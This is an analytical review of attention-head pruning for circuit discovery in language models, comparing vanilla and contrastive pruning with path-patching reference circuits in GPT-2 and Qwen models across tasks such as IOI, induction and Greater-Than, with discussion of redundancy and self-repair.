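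This could affect real tasks. A head that copies a name may write "Mary" on the clean prompt and some other name on the corrupted one. If the two outputs are about equally large, the change raises the head's score under the main-text formula but has little effect under the appendix algorithm. An induction head that is active when a name repeats and nearly inactive otherwise should score well under both.

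Using FLAP's variance instead of the norm would change the vanilla ranking in this example. If the two numbers for each head came from two samples, the vanilla scores would be 0.5 for the steady head, 2 for the one that switches on and 4.5 for the one that changes direction, so the steady head would drop from first place to last. The differences between clean and corrupted scores would still be 0, 2 and 0.

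Andersen and colleagues present the main-text formula and the appendix algorithm as the same method, so their results support contrasting clean and corrupted prompts in general more clearly than they support either formula.

### Heads that a task needs but that do not change

Andersen and colleagues distinguish context-sensitive heads, which show their pattern only when particular tokens are present, from task-critical heads, which the model needs to solve the task. An induction head in the induction task is both, but a previous-token head can be task-critical without being context-sensitive.

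Contrastive pruning selects for context-sensitivity, so it may remove a necessary head that varies little with context. Vanilla pruning does not have this bias if its score is a norm. For this reason, Andersen and colleagues eventually merge the heads that the two methods keep.

In the induction task, either contrastive formula would give the previous-token head a score close to zero, even though the head is essential. The clean prompt is "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl", and the corrupted prompt ends in "Tr" instead of "Cl". The head does its essential work at "aire", where it attends to the "Cl" before it. In a model such as GPT-2, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so changing the last token leaves the head's activation at "aire" exactly the same. At the final token, the head attends to "There" in both runs, so its output should be nearly the same there too.

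Comparison with a reference circuit might not expose the mistake, because path patching can also miss a head whose output is the same on clean and corrupted inputs. The performance test can miss it too, because removing a head only replaces its clean activation with its corrupted one. Here the two are equal at the position that matters, so the head's contribution there doesn't change.

A head's output can vary even when its attention pattern stays the same, because the output also depends on the information at the positions it attends to. Suppose a previous-token head puts all its attention on the preceding token. It passes on information about John after "John" and about Alex after "Alex". The vectors that enter the output matrix therefore differ, even though the attention weights are the same. FLAP and Contrastive-FLAP score these vectors, not the attention weights, so the head can get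 a contrastive score well above zero.

Whether that happens in the IOI task depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompt. In Andersen and colleagues' printed example, "Alex" replaces only the second "John". The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit play their role at the token just after the first "John", where the two runs are still identical. But just after the second name, the same heads attend to "John" in one run and "Alex" in the other, so they could get a substantial score for a difference unrelated to that role.

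The appendix labels the corrupted prompts "ABB → XYZ", which suggests that new names replace all the old ones. In that case, the previous-token heads would also read different names at the position where their output matters, and contrastive pruning would be more likely to keep them. Predicting a head's score therefore requires knowing which tokens the corrupted prompt changes and where the head's output matters, as well as whether the head is context-insensitive.

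The opposite error is also possible, because replacing a name changes the activations of any head that carries information about that name, whether or not the information helps with the task. A matched pair removes many irrelevant differences, but some of those that remain may not belong to the computation under study.

### Choosing how many heads to remove

Ranking heads by score doesn't determine how many to prune. In ordinary pruning, the user sets the sparsity in advance, perhaps to fit a model into a certain amount of memory, but there is no such target when searching for a circuit. Andersen and colleagues prune to many levels of sparsity, measure how much of the logit difference each remaining set of heads restores, and look for a sudden drop, which they call a cliff point. They stop just before it because they assume that the next heads to be pruned include some that the task needs.

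Suppose the remaining heads restore 92% of the logit difference at a sparsity of 0.60, 90% at 0.65, 88% at 0.70 and 55% at 0.75. The sharp drop comes between 0.70 and 0.75, so the method would stop at 0.70. In GPT-2 Small, that leaves 43 or 44 of the 144 heads.

Andersen and colleagues require a minimum sparsity of 0.6, which would leave about 58 heads in GPT-2 Small. They then consider three options: the first drop after 0.6, the largest drop after 0.6, and a fixed sparsity of 0.75, which would leave 36 heads. For the merged sets, they try all combinations of the vanilla and contrastive options and choose the one with the best trade-off between performance and size. To compare pruning with path patching, they describe another rule, taking the smallest pruned set that matches the path-patching circuit's performance.

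The cliff point depends on the model's behaviour, unlike the head scores, but it affects only how many heads remain because the ranking is fixed. Each set is the previous one minus the heads with the next-lowest scores, so if a necessary head ranks near the bottom, pruning removes it early and never restores it. To keep it, the researchers would have to stop earlier and retain every head that ranks above it, including those the task does not need.

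A cliff can also be hard to interpret when heads overlap in function. The IOI circuit has backup name movers, so pruning could remove some of the regular name movers without a large drop in performance. The cliff might appear only when one of the last backups is removed, after the main heads are gone. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, tests of importance often assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, and redundancy violates this assumption.

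Livertovsky and colleagues object to setting sparsity levels by hand and scoring each head in isolation, both of which are common in head pruning. For classification tasks, they record how each head's attention differs between classes and group heads that behave alike. They measure how well separated the groups are for every possible number of groups, then choose the number at the "knee" of the resulting curve, where additional groups bring little improvement. They keep the head with the highest gradient score from each group and at least one head in every layer, then train the pruned model further.

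Like a cliff point, the knee uses the shape of a curve to choose the sparsity instead of presetting it. Andersen and colleagues' curve measures performance on the task, while Livertovsky and colleagues' measures how distinct the groups are. Grouping avoids keeping several copies of the same function, which is useful for a small model. It could be a drawback for a circuit, because the three name movers in IOI have much the same function and the full model uses all of them.

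### Why the scores do not measure causal effects

Vanilla pruning scores a head by combining weights with the size or variation of activations on clean prompts, while contrastive pruning combines weights with a difference in activations. None of these formulas includes the logits, so the scores don't measure a head's causal effect, which is the change in the model's answer when something about the head changes.

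Suppose head A's output changes by 4 between the clean and corrupted prompts, but no later part of the model uses that change. Head B's output changes by only 1, and each unit of that change moves the logit difference by 1. With equal weights, contrastive pruning ranks A above B, even though intervening on A would change the logit difference by 0 and intervening on B would change it by 1. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they describe the components that vanilla pruning finds as "statistically important rather than causally relevant".

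Gradients supply part of the missing information. Michel and colleagues multiply a head's output by the sensitivity of the loss to that output, so head A would get a score of 0. Attribution patching multiplies the difference in activations between matched prompts by the gradient of the answer's score. Contrastive-FLAP multiplies the same kind of difference by the head's own weights instead, which reflect how strongly the head writes to the residual stream but not what later layers do with the result. Without the gradient, the method needs no backward pass and so takes less compute.

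Gradient scores are linear approximations, and Livertovsky and colleagues criticise gradient-based pruning for mainly keeping heads close to the output. FLAP standardises scores within each layer, which avoids comparing raw scores across layers but doesn't test whether early or late heads matter more.

The same caution applies to inspecting attention patterns. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recounts experiments in which Jain and Wallace (2019) replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and obtained the same predictions. It also describes studies in which removing the tokens that received the most attention often made little difference. A head's activity, or a change in that activity, can suggest where to look for a circuit, but only an intervention such as path patching can show whether the model's answer depends on the head.

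## Which of the two keeps the heads a task needs?

In GPT-2 Small, vanilla pruning can retain about the same share of the reference heads as contrastive pruning, but only by keeping many more heads in total. Andersen and colleagues compared the two methods on induction, IOI, Greater-Than, gendered pronouns and docstrings in GPT-2 Small (144 heads), GPT-2 Large (720), Qwen2.5-0.5B (336) and Qwen2.5-7B (784). The pruning scores come from 200 samples per task, and the reference circuits from 100.

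### At equal performance

The first comparison covers only GPT-2 Small and holds performance fixed. For each task, Andersen and colleagues took the smallest pruned set that performed as well as the path-patching circuit. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Method | Sparsity | Heads kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.45 | about 79 | 86.61% |
| Contrastive | 0.68 | about 46 | 86.17% |

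Keeping 79 of the 144 heads at random would give a recall of about 55%, and keeping 46 at random would give about 32%. Both methods therefore do better than chance, contrastive pruning by a wider margin.

On every task, path patching found a smaller circuit than either method did, at least 47.62% smaller than the vanilla set and at least 4.17% smaller than the contrastive set. The reference circuits average about 20 heads.

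The two methods differ greatly on the gendered-pronoun task. The reference circuit has five heads and restores 74.74% of the logit difference. Vanilla pruning needed 87 heads to restore 72.98%, while contrastive pruning needed 38 to restore 74.78%. Those 38 included all five reference heads, plus 33 that path patching left out.

Readers cannot check most of the individual task results behind this comparison. Andersen and colleagues refer to a table for the matched-performance results, but the printed table reports a different experiment, in which cliff points set the sparsity, and an appendix table repeats the same numbers. The averages above and the pronoun figures appear only in the text. The paper's bibliographic record lists only version 1, from November 2025, and no corrected version seems to have followed.

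The two minimum percentages allow a partial reconstruction of the missing table, if it used the same reference circuits as the printed one. A figure of 47.62% smaller fits only the induction reference, which has 22 heads, and the other set would then have 42. A figure of 4.17% smaller fits only the docstring reference, which has 46 heads, and the other set would then have 48. On this reading, vanilla pruning matched path patching on induction with 42 heads, which would be a far better result than its result in the printed table.

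### At the cliff points

The published table covers all four models, and the results below are for GPT-2 Small. In this comparison, each method stops at a cliff point, the sparsity just before performance drops suddenly, so the two sets of heads can differ in both size and performance. The number in brackets after each task is the size of its reference circuit. The counts of reference heads and the precision figures are calculated from the published sizes and recalls.

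| Task | Method | Heads kept | Reference heads kept | Recall | Precision | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (21) | Vanilla | 49 | 17 | 80.95% | 35% | 93.51% |
| IOI (21) | Contrastive | 22 | 16 | 76.19% | 73% | 67.34% |
| Greater-Than (8) | Vanilla | 16 | 3 | 37.50% | 19% | 7.63% |
| Greater-Than (8) | Contrastive | 31 | 7 | 87.50% | 23% | 69.38% |
| Pronouns (5) | Vanilla | 35 | 3 | 60.00% | 9% | 33.41% |
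| Pronouns (5) | Contrastive | 29 | 4 | 80.00% | 14% | 32.44% |
| Induction (22) | Vanilla | 9 | 3 | 13.64% | 33% | 48.95% |
| Induction (22) | Contrastive | 45 | 20 | 90.91% | 44% | 89.39% |
| Docstring (46) | Vanilla | 23 | unclear | unclear | unclear | 36.33% |
| Docstring (46) | Contrastive | 52 | 33 | 71.73% | 63% | 69.39% |

The paper gives vanilla pruning's recall on the docstring task as 36.33%, the same number as its performance. This is probably a copying error, since no whole number of heads out of 46 gives that percentage.

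Contrastive pruning has much higher recall than vanilla pruning on induction and slightly lower recall on IOI. On each task, the method with higher recall also kept more heads. The contrastive set is five times the size of the vanilla set on induction, while the vanilla set is more than twice the size of the contrastive set on IOI. Keeping more heads can't lower recall, which reaches 100% if nothing is pruned, so some of the difference on each task comes from where the researchers stopped pruning.

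Precision corrects for part of this by dividing the number of reference heads by the number of heads kept:

- On induction, it is 3/9 = 33% for vanilla pruning and 20/45 = 44% for contrastive pruning.
- On IOI, it is 17/49 = 35% for vanilla pruning and 16/22 = 73% for contrastive pruning.

Randomly chosen heads would have a precision of about 15% on either task, because the reference circuits contain 22 and 21 of the 144 heads. Contrastive pruning is more selective at these cliff points on both tasks, including the one where its recall is lower. It is also more selective on Greater-Than and gendered pronouns, although most of the heads it keeps there are outside the reference circuits.

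The induction result looks much less lopsided when each set is compared with a random set of the same size. The vanilla set has three reference heads among its nine, and a random set would have one or two. The contrastive set has 20 among its 45, and a random set would have about seven. Contrastive pruning has the better result, but a set of nine heads could not have exceeded 41% recall (9/22), however good the ranking.

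### Why a more precise circuit can perform worse

Precision also does not show which method keeps the heads a task needs. On IOI, contrastive pruning keeps 22 heads, 16 of them in the reference circuit, and restores 67% of the logit difference. Vanilla pruning keeps 49 heads, 17 of them in the reference circuit, and restores 94%. Path patching restores 97% with 21 heads, so circuit size alone does not explain why contrastive pruning restores less.

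The vanilla set has one more reference head than the contrastive set and 26 more heads from outside the reference. Either difference could explain its better performance. Some reference heads matter far more than others, so the five that contrastive pruning misses may include an important one. Heads outside the reference can also contribute, because path patching excludes any head whose measured effect falls below its thresholds. We can't tell which explanation is right from recall and precision, because they weight every head equally.

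Andersen and colleagues compared the contrastive set with the path-patching circuit and found every kind of IOI head in both. The contrastive set also contained heads with no identified role in the task. Having at least one head of each kind is evidently not enough to reproduce the full model's performance.

Gendered pronouns show more clearly how much a few heads can matter. The contrastive set at the cliff point has 29 heads, including four of the five reference heads, and restores 32%. The 38-head contrastive set from the matched comparison includes all five and restores 75%. If both sets come from the same ranking, adding nine heads more than doubled the performance restored, though only one of the nine is in the reference.

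The method is supposed to stop at a cliff point, just before a sharp drop, but in this example performance had already fallen from 75% to 32% by the time it stopped. Vanilla pruning on Greater-Than stopped at 16 heads, which restore less than 8%. This is probably because Andersen and colleagues chose cliff points by testing combinations of vanilla and contrastive sets, so each set had to work well with the other rather than by itself. The nine-head induction set therefore makes more sense as a small addition to the 45 contrastive heads.

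Those nine heads restore 48.95%, exactly the same score as path patching's eight-head induction circuit. Two different sets of heads would be unlikely to match to two decimal places if each made its own contribution. One explanation is that both are close to the score with no working heads at all. The measure compares "aire" with "istan" after the token "Cl", and "Claire" is a common name while "Clistan" is not, so the token itself and the MLP blocks could favour "aire" without any help from induction. A similar effect might explain why only four of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads, found by path patching, restore 63.71% on this task. If this explanation is right, nearly all of the vanilla set's 48.95% comes from outside the set.

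On the docstring task, the mismatch between recall and performance is reversed. The contrastive set contains only 33 of the 46 reference heads but restores 69%, while the reference circuit restores 65%. Andersen and colleagues conclude that recall alone is not enough to judge a circuit and that the path-patching circuit may not be the only good one.

### How long the reference heads survive

Comparing single sets of heads doesn't show what would happen at other sizes. For GPT-2 Small, Andersen and colleagues therefore also tracked how many reference heads remained as they pruned through each ranking, raising the sparsity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They summarise each ranking by its half-life, the sparsity at which half of the reference heads are gone. A higher half-life is better because it means pruning removed more of the other heads first.

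A random ranking would have a half-life of about 0.5. A perfect ranking would remove every non-reference head before any reference head, and the last column below shows roughly the half-life it would achieve. For IOI, it would have removed half of the 21 reference heads when only 10 or 11 heads were left, a sparsity of about 0.93.

| Task | Vanilla | Contrastive | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
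| IOI | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Induction | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Docstring | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 to 0.88 |

(The docstring range reflects the two reference circuits the paper uses for that task, with 46 and 36 heads.)

Contrastive pruning has the higher half-life on every task except IOI. On induction, vanilla pruning is down to half of the reference heads when about 27 heads remain in total, while contrastive pruning reaches that point at about 19. The advantage is real but much smaller than it appears from the recalls of 14% and 91%.

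The half-lives also complicate the precision result for IOI. At a sparsity of 0.92, vanilla pruning leaves about 12 heads, including about half of the 21 reference heads, so its precision is close to 90%. When contrastive pruning is down to half of the reference heads, about 14 heads remain, so its precision is roughly 75%. The top-ranked heads in vanilla pruning therefore match the reference at least as well as those in contrastive pruning. Vanilla pruning's precision is 35% at the cliff point because the 49 heads left there include many weaker candidates.

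Andersen and colleagues argue that vanilla pruning often removes context-sensitive heads, such as the induction heads that IOI requires. The IOI half-life offers little support for this as a general account of the task. It can't rule out that vanilla pruning removes particular context-sensitive heads early, though, because it only counts how many reference heads remain and not which ones.

The two methods can rank differently by first loss than by half-life. On the induction task, vanilla pruning removes its first reference head at a sparsity of 0.13, after about 19 heads have gone. Contrastive pruning removes its first at 0.57, after about 82, so it can discard about four times as many heads before losing any part of the reference. Andersen and colleagues report a similar trend on IOI, even though vanilla pruning has a slightly higher half-life there.

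When a reference circuit is small, the half-life can depend on where one or two heads fall in the ranking. The Greater-Than reference circuit has eight heads, and Andersen and colleagues describe the two methods' curves as nearly identical, although the half-lives are 0.88 and 0.92. The half-lives differ more on gendered pronouns, at 0.70 and 0.81, but that reference circuit has only five heads.

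All these measures score agreement with path patching, which tends to miss heads that do the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts. Contrastive pruning may therefore match the reference better partly because it also tends to miss these heads.

### Larger models

In the larger models, contrastive pruning usually does better, but with more exceptions. Each cell under a method gives the number of heads kept, then recall, then performance, with percentages rounded.

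| Model and task | Reference heads | Vanilla | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, IOI | 193 | 186, 46%, 70% | 107, 36%, 51% |
| GPT-2 Large, Greater-Than | 27 | 186, 74%, 107% | 150, 78%, 99% |
| GPT-2 Large, pronouns | 73 | 244, 67%, 68% | 179, 67%, 98% |
| GPT-2 Large, induction | 67 | 107, 36%, 42% | 121, 64%, 97% |
| GPT-2 Large, docstring | 122 | 201, 57%, 75% | 71, 28%, 45% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 62 | 19, 21%, 18% | 113, 68%, 83% |
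| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Greater-Than | 20 | 53, 60%, 34% | 130, 95%, 87% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, pronouns | 25 | 70, 56%, 62% | 59, 40%, 55% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, induction | 18 | 83, 56%, 59% | 127, 100%, 93% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, docstring | 34 | 19, 19%, 35% | 133, 86%, 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | 221 | 195, 41%, 9% | 219, 55%, 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Greater-Than | 34 | 195, 53%, 30% | 132, 47%, 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 125 | 195, 42%, 2% | 250, 56%, 21% |
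| Qwen2.5-7B, induction | 10 | 148, 50%, 77% | 101, 50%, 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, docstring | 150 | 195, 47%, 36% | 258, 71%, 71% |

Contrastive pruning has higher recall than vanilla pruning in nine of the 15 comparisons, equal recall in two and lower recall in four. It performs better in ten of the 15. Its precision is higher on every task in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B, but only on induction in Qwen2.5-0.5B. On several tasks in that model, vanilla pruning keeps very few heads (19 each on IOI and docstrings), which helps its precision but leaves out most of the reference heads.

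The gendered-pronoun results for GPT-2 Large are among the clearest in favour of contrastive pruning. Both methods keep 49 of the 73 reference heads, but the contrastive set has 65 fewer heads and restores 98% of the logit difference, compared with 68% for the other set. On the same task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results favour the other method. The contrastive set has 11 fewer heads, but its recall, precision and performance are all lower.

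Contrastive pruning also has lower recall and performance on IOI and docstrings in GPT-2 Large, but higher precision. It keeps far fewer heads, 107 instead of 186 on IOI and 71 instead of 201 on docstrings, so the comparison does not show that its ranking is worse. Still, the sets it keeps are poor substitutes for the circuit because they restore only about half of the logit difference.

On Greater-Than in Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive pruning keeps 16 reference heads and vanilla pruning keeps 18, but the contrastive set restores 84% and the vanilla set 30%. On induction in the same model, each method keeps five of the ten reference heads, and the vanilla set performs better. Recall is evidently a poor guide to whether a set of heads can do the task.

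Neither method does well on gendered pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. The contrastive set has 250 heads and includes 70 of the 125 in the reference circuit, but it restores only 21%. The path-patching circuit restores 69%.

Four of the five vanilla sets for Qwen2.5-7B have 195 heads, a quarter of the model's total. This matches the fixed sparsity of 0.75 that Andersen and colleagues allow as an alternative to the two cliff points. Three of these sets restore between 2% and 30%, and the fourth restores 36%. Larger sets might have done better, so the poor results may reflect the cut-off as well as the vanilla ranking.

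The reference circuits in the larger models are also less settled. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, Andersen and colleagues use a 221-head reference here and a 121-head one in a later comparison. The docstring recalls for Qwen2.5-0.5B do not correspond to whole numbers of heads out of the 34 listed, but they fit a 42-head circuit found with another path-patching setting. Small differences in recall in these models are therefore weak evidence.

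### An earlier test in a 66-billion-parameter model

Before contrastive pruning was introduced, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied whether ordinary pruning spares induction heads in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. They used OPT-66B, a Meta language model with 4,608 attention heads, and scored each head by how sensitive the model's loss is to its output, using the gradient method of Michel and colleagues. They did this for 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. They then removed the lowest-scoring heads 10% at a time.

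Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads had been pruned. Bansal and colleagues also measured how pruning affected induction. They ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens and scored each head on the two things an induction head does: prefix matching (attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence) and copying (raising that token's logit). They then summed each score over all the heads and tracked how much of the total remained as they pruned heads based on importance averaged over the 14 tasks.

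Removing 20% of the heads left most of the prefix-matching total intact, and the total began to fall steeply only after 40% were removed. The copying total fell steadily from the start, so even heads ranked as unimportant can copy. The early rounds of pruning mostly kept the heads that do prefix matching, which is the more distinctive part of induction.

Later rounds of pruning preserved the induction heads less well. Prefix matching started to fall steeply well before 70% pruning, where average accuracy was still nearly intact. Some tasks also relied on induction heads more than others. Bansal and colleagues claim only that induction heads overlap with the heads that score as important, not that they cause the model's success on these tasks.

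They also swapped rankings between tasks, and the result is relevant to the use of recall. With no worked examples in the prompt, they pruned 70% of the heads using the ranking for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, and then measured accuracy on two commonsense-reasoning tasks, COPA and Winogrande. The remaining heads included 71% of the top-ranked heads for COPA and 76% for Winogrande. Accuracy on both tasks was still much lower than when they pruned using each task's own ranking. As with the contrastive IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, keeping about three-quarters of the right heads was not enough.

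## Why do the results differ from task to task?

Contrastive pruning ranks the reference heads better than vanilla pruning on induction, slightly worse on IOI, and about equally well on Greater-Than. Four features of a task could account for this: how researchers corrupt its prompts, whether it needs heads that behave the same way on the original and corrupted prompts, how its heads back up or oppose one another, and how much of the computation happens in the MLP blocks. Researchers have found evidence of all four in language models. But Andersen and colleagues corrupted each task's prompts in only one way and did not vary any of the other features separately, so all four are only possible explanations of their results.

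### What the corrupted prompt leaves unchanged

A contrastive score reflects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt partly defines the task. The corrupted prompts for these three tasks remove very different information.

| Task | Clean ending | Corrupted ending | What stays the same | Where activations can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | "There Cl" | "There Tr" | everything before the last token, including "Claire" | the last token only |
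| IOI | "John bought a drink for" | "Alex bought a drink for" | the names John and Mary in the first clause | from the third name ("John" or "Alex") onwards |
| Greater-Than | "1873 to 18" | "1801 to 18" | the century, and the need for a later year | from "73" onwards |

The induction pair comes closest to switching a single mechanism on and off. "Claire" is in both prompts, but "Tr" has no earlier occurrence for an induction head to match. The two runs are identical until the last token, where the induction head acts, so it is unsurprising that contrastive pruning has its clearest advantage on this task.

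In the IOI pair, the corrupted prompt removes the repetition but still contains two names that the model could copy, so the contrast isolates the detection of the repeated name and whatever depends on it. A name mover head might attend almost entirely to "Mary" on the clean prompt and divide its attention between "Mary" and "John" on the corrupted one. Its output would then change less than that of a head that switches off completely. If the corrupted prompt replaces all the names with new ones, as the dataset command in Andersen and colleagues' appendix suggests, the name movers also copy different names in the two runs, so the contrast mixes detecting a repetition with copying a name.

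The two prompts in the Greater-Than pair pose mostly the same task. After "1801 to 18", the model still has to give a later year, but any ending from 02 to 98 is valid, instead of only 74 to 98. A head that passes on the last two digits of the starting year does so in both runs, carrying "73" in one and "01" in the other.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, tested whether this choice of year matters. Their method starts from the last residual vector in GPT-2 Small and works backwards to find which heads and MLP blocks contributed to it. Each vector y in the stream is a sum of contributions, and the method scores a contribution z by how close it is to the total:

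closeness(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0),

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the sum of all the closeness values gives each contribution's share. Suppose three contributions are (3, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), so y is (4, 0). Their closeness values are 3, 2 and 0, and their shares are 60%, 40% and 0%. The method keeps contributions above a threshold, 3% in this experiment, then repeats the calculation for whatever fed into them. The connections that remain are the information flow routes.

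Ferrando and Voita's method takes one forward pass and doesn't swap activations. On IOI it took 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes. They count a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its connections stays in the routes.

Hanna and colleagues, who first described the Greater-Than circuit, used "01" as the starting year in their corrupted prompts. With this template, every head that was important on the original prompts was also important on the corrupted ones. When the starting year was "00" instead, the Greater-Than heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita explain that "01" still requires a comparison, because the model has to rule out "00". They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template that a person chose.

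This is the most direct evidence that the corrupted prompt affects which heads stand out. It does not show that path patching misses the Greater-Than heads when the year is 1801, and Andersen and colleagues found eight heads that way. A head can be equally important on both prompts but carry different information in each, and swapping its output would reveal that difference.

For contrastive pruning, the result may depend on which of the two published formulas researchers use. Subtracting activations would register the change from "73" to "01", but subtracting scores would give almost nothing if the head is equally active in both runs. A near-zero difference in scores might explain why the vanilla and contrastive curves are nearly identical on Greater-Than, but Andersen and colleagues did not repeat the task with 1800 as the starting year.

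### Heads that are needed but do not change

Some heads do the same thing on both the usual and the comparison prompts, even though the task depends on them. Ferrando and Voita measured this on IOI by comparing the usual prompts with prompts that contain three different names. The routes for the usual prompts consisted largely of heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, but also included several others that were active on nearly every prompt. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita looked at the difference between the two sets of prompts.

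The previous-token heads were also important on both sets, although they belong to the IOI circuit. Subtracting one set from the other therefore removes generic heads, as intended, but can also hide part of the mechanism. Ferrando and Voita found that previous-token heads are also important on ordinary text in Llama 2, a larger model.

Their measurements show that such heads exist, but provide little evidence of how much they affect pruning. Andersen and colleagues propose that vanilla pruning keeps needed heads of this kind that contrastive pruning removes. Their merged sets, which combine the heads kept by the two methods, allow a rough check. If the proposal is right, the merged sets should contain more of the reference heads than the contrastive sets alone.

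In GPT-2 Small it brings in three more heads on IOI, two on the docstring task and one on gendered pronouns, but none on induction or Greater-Than. The induction result is only weak evidence against the proposal, even though that task cannot work without a previous-token head. The vanilla set for induction has only nine heads, and seven of them were already in the contrastive set, so there was little to add. The paper does not identify the three extra IOI heads, which may not be previous-token heads.

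### Heads that can replace one another

Tasks also differ in how their heads work together. Suppose two heads each write 1 into the residual stream on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later part of the model gives the right answer if it receives at least 1. The answer stays right if either head is removed, because the other is enough, but not if both are removed.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They distinguish it from an AND gate, where the later part needs both heads, and an ADDER gate, where each head contributes separately. They built a one-layer transformer with two heads to reproduce all three. If x is the sum of the heads' outputs, the output is max(x − 1, 0) for the AND gate and 1 − max(1 − x, 0) for the OR gate. For the ADDER gate, the output is x, and the second head writes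 1.5 instead of 1.

| Heads left on | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Path patching swaps one head at a time, so it measures an effect of zero for each head in the OR gate, and both could be missing from the reference circuit. ACDC does slightly better because its removals are permanent. Once it removes the first head it tests, the other becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it.

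The activation scores do not have this problem, because neither formula depends on what later components do with the heads' outputs. If the vanilla score is a norm and the weights are equal, each head in the OR gate has a vanilla score of 1. Its contrastive score is also 1, and both scores would be the same in the AND gate. Redundancy therefore distorts the causal reference more directly than it distorts the pruning scores. If pruning keeps both OR heads and the reference has neither, they lower pruning's precision even though they produce the answer.

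Researchers can detect redundant heads by starting with the corrupted run and restoring one head's clean output. This is called denoising, and the usual method, which corrupts one head in a clean run, is called noising. When two heads act as an OR gate, restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1. An AND gate needs both heads, so denoising one head at a time misses these pairs, which noising finds.

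Chen and colleagues used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 Small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two connections into the same component, repeating this 30 times for each component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

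In the IOI circuit, AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates mostly combine heads of the same kind, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers add their contributions in the final output.

Chen and colleagues also removed whole circuits from the model on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical-agreement task. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising did more damage than removing one of the same size found with noising alone. This suggests that noising, the usual direction, misses connections that can compensate when others are removed.

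If IOI has more OR gates than induction or Greater-Than, that could explain why pruning agrees better with the reference on some tasks. Chen and colleagues' counts can't establish whether it does, because the proportions depend heavily on the search method. ACDC produced similar numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while a method that learns which connections to keep produced mostly ADDER ones. The labels are also unreliable when the noising and denoising circuits differ greatly in size, because ADDER connections then get the wrong label.

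### Self-repair and opposing heads

In an OR gate, both heads are active all the time. Language models also have parts that change what they do when another part fails, such as the backup name movers in IOI. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of an entire attention layer with its output on another prompt, then measured how the contributions of later layers changed.

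After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP blocks normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, but they lowered it less once the layer that promoted that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small effect from ablation does not mean a component is unimportant. Their model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts during training), so dropout is not necessary for this self-repair.

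Removing a whole layer is drastic, and facts are only one kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models and ran the models on ordinary training text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to the correct token's logit, with how much that logit fell when they removed the head. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

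They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Even the last step before the logits contributes. This step, called LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

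change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and the LayerNorm scale ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5, even though no other head or MLP block has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair.

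The results also depend on how researchers remove a head. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where it helped most. S fell in about 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

Self-repair and OR gates can affect pruning in different ways. Both heads in an OR gate are active in the intact model, so an activation score can find them. A backup head may do little until another head fails. If so, neither its vanilla nor its contrastive score will reflect its importance. Path patching can also miss such a head, as it at first missed most of the backup name movers.

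Path patching partly limits self-repair by holding the other heads fixed while the change travels to the receiver. But if the receiver is another head, everything after it runs normally, so later heads can still compensate.

Heads that lower the correct answer's logit create a different mismatch. Vanilla and contrastive scores do not depend on the direction of a head's effect on that logit, so a strongly active negative name mover can get a high score even though keeping it lowers the logit difference that the researchers use to judge the pruned set.

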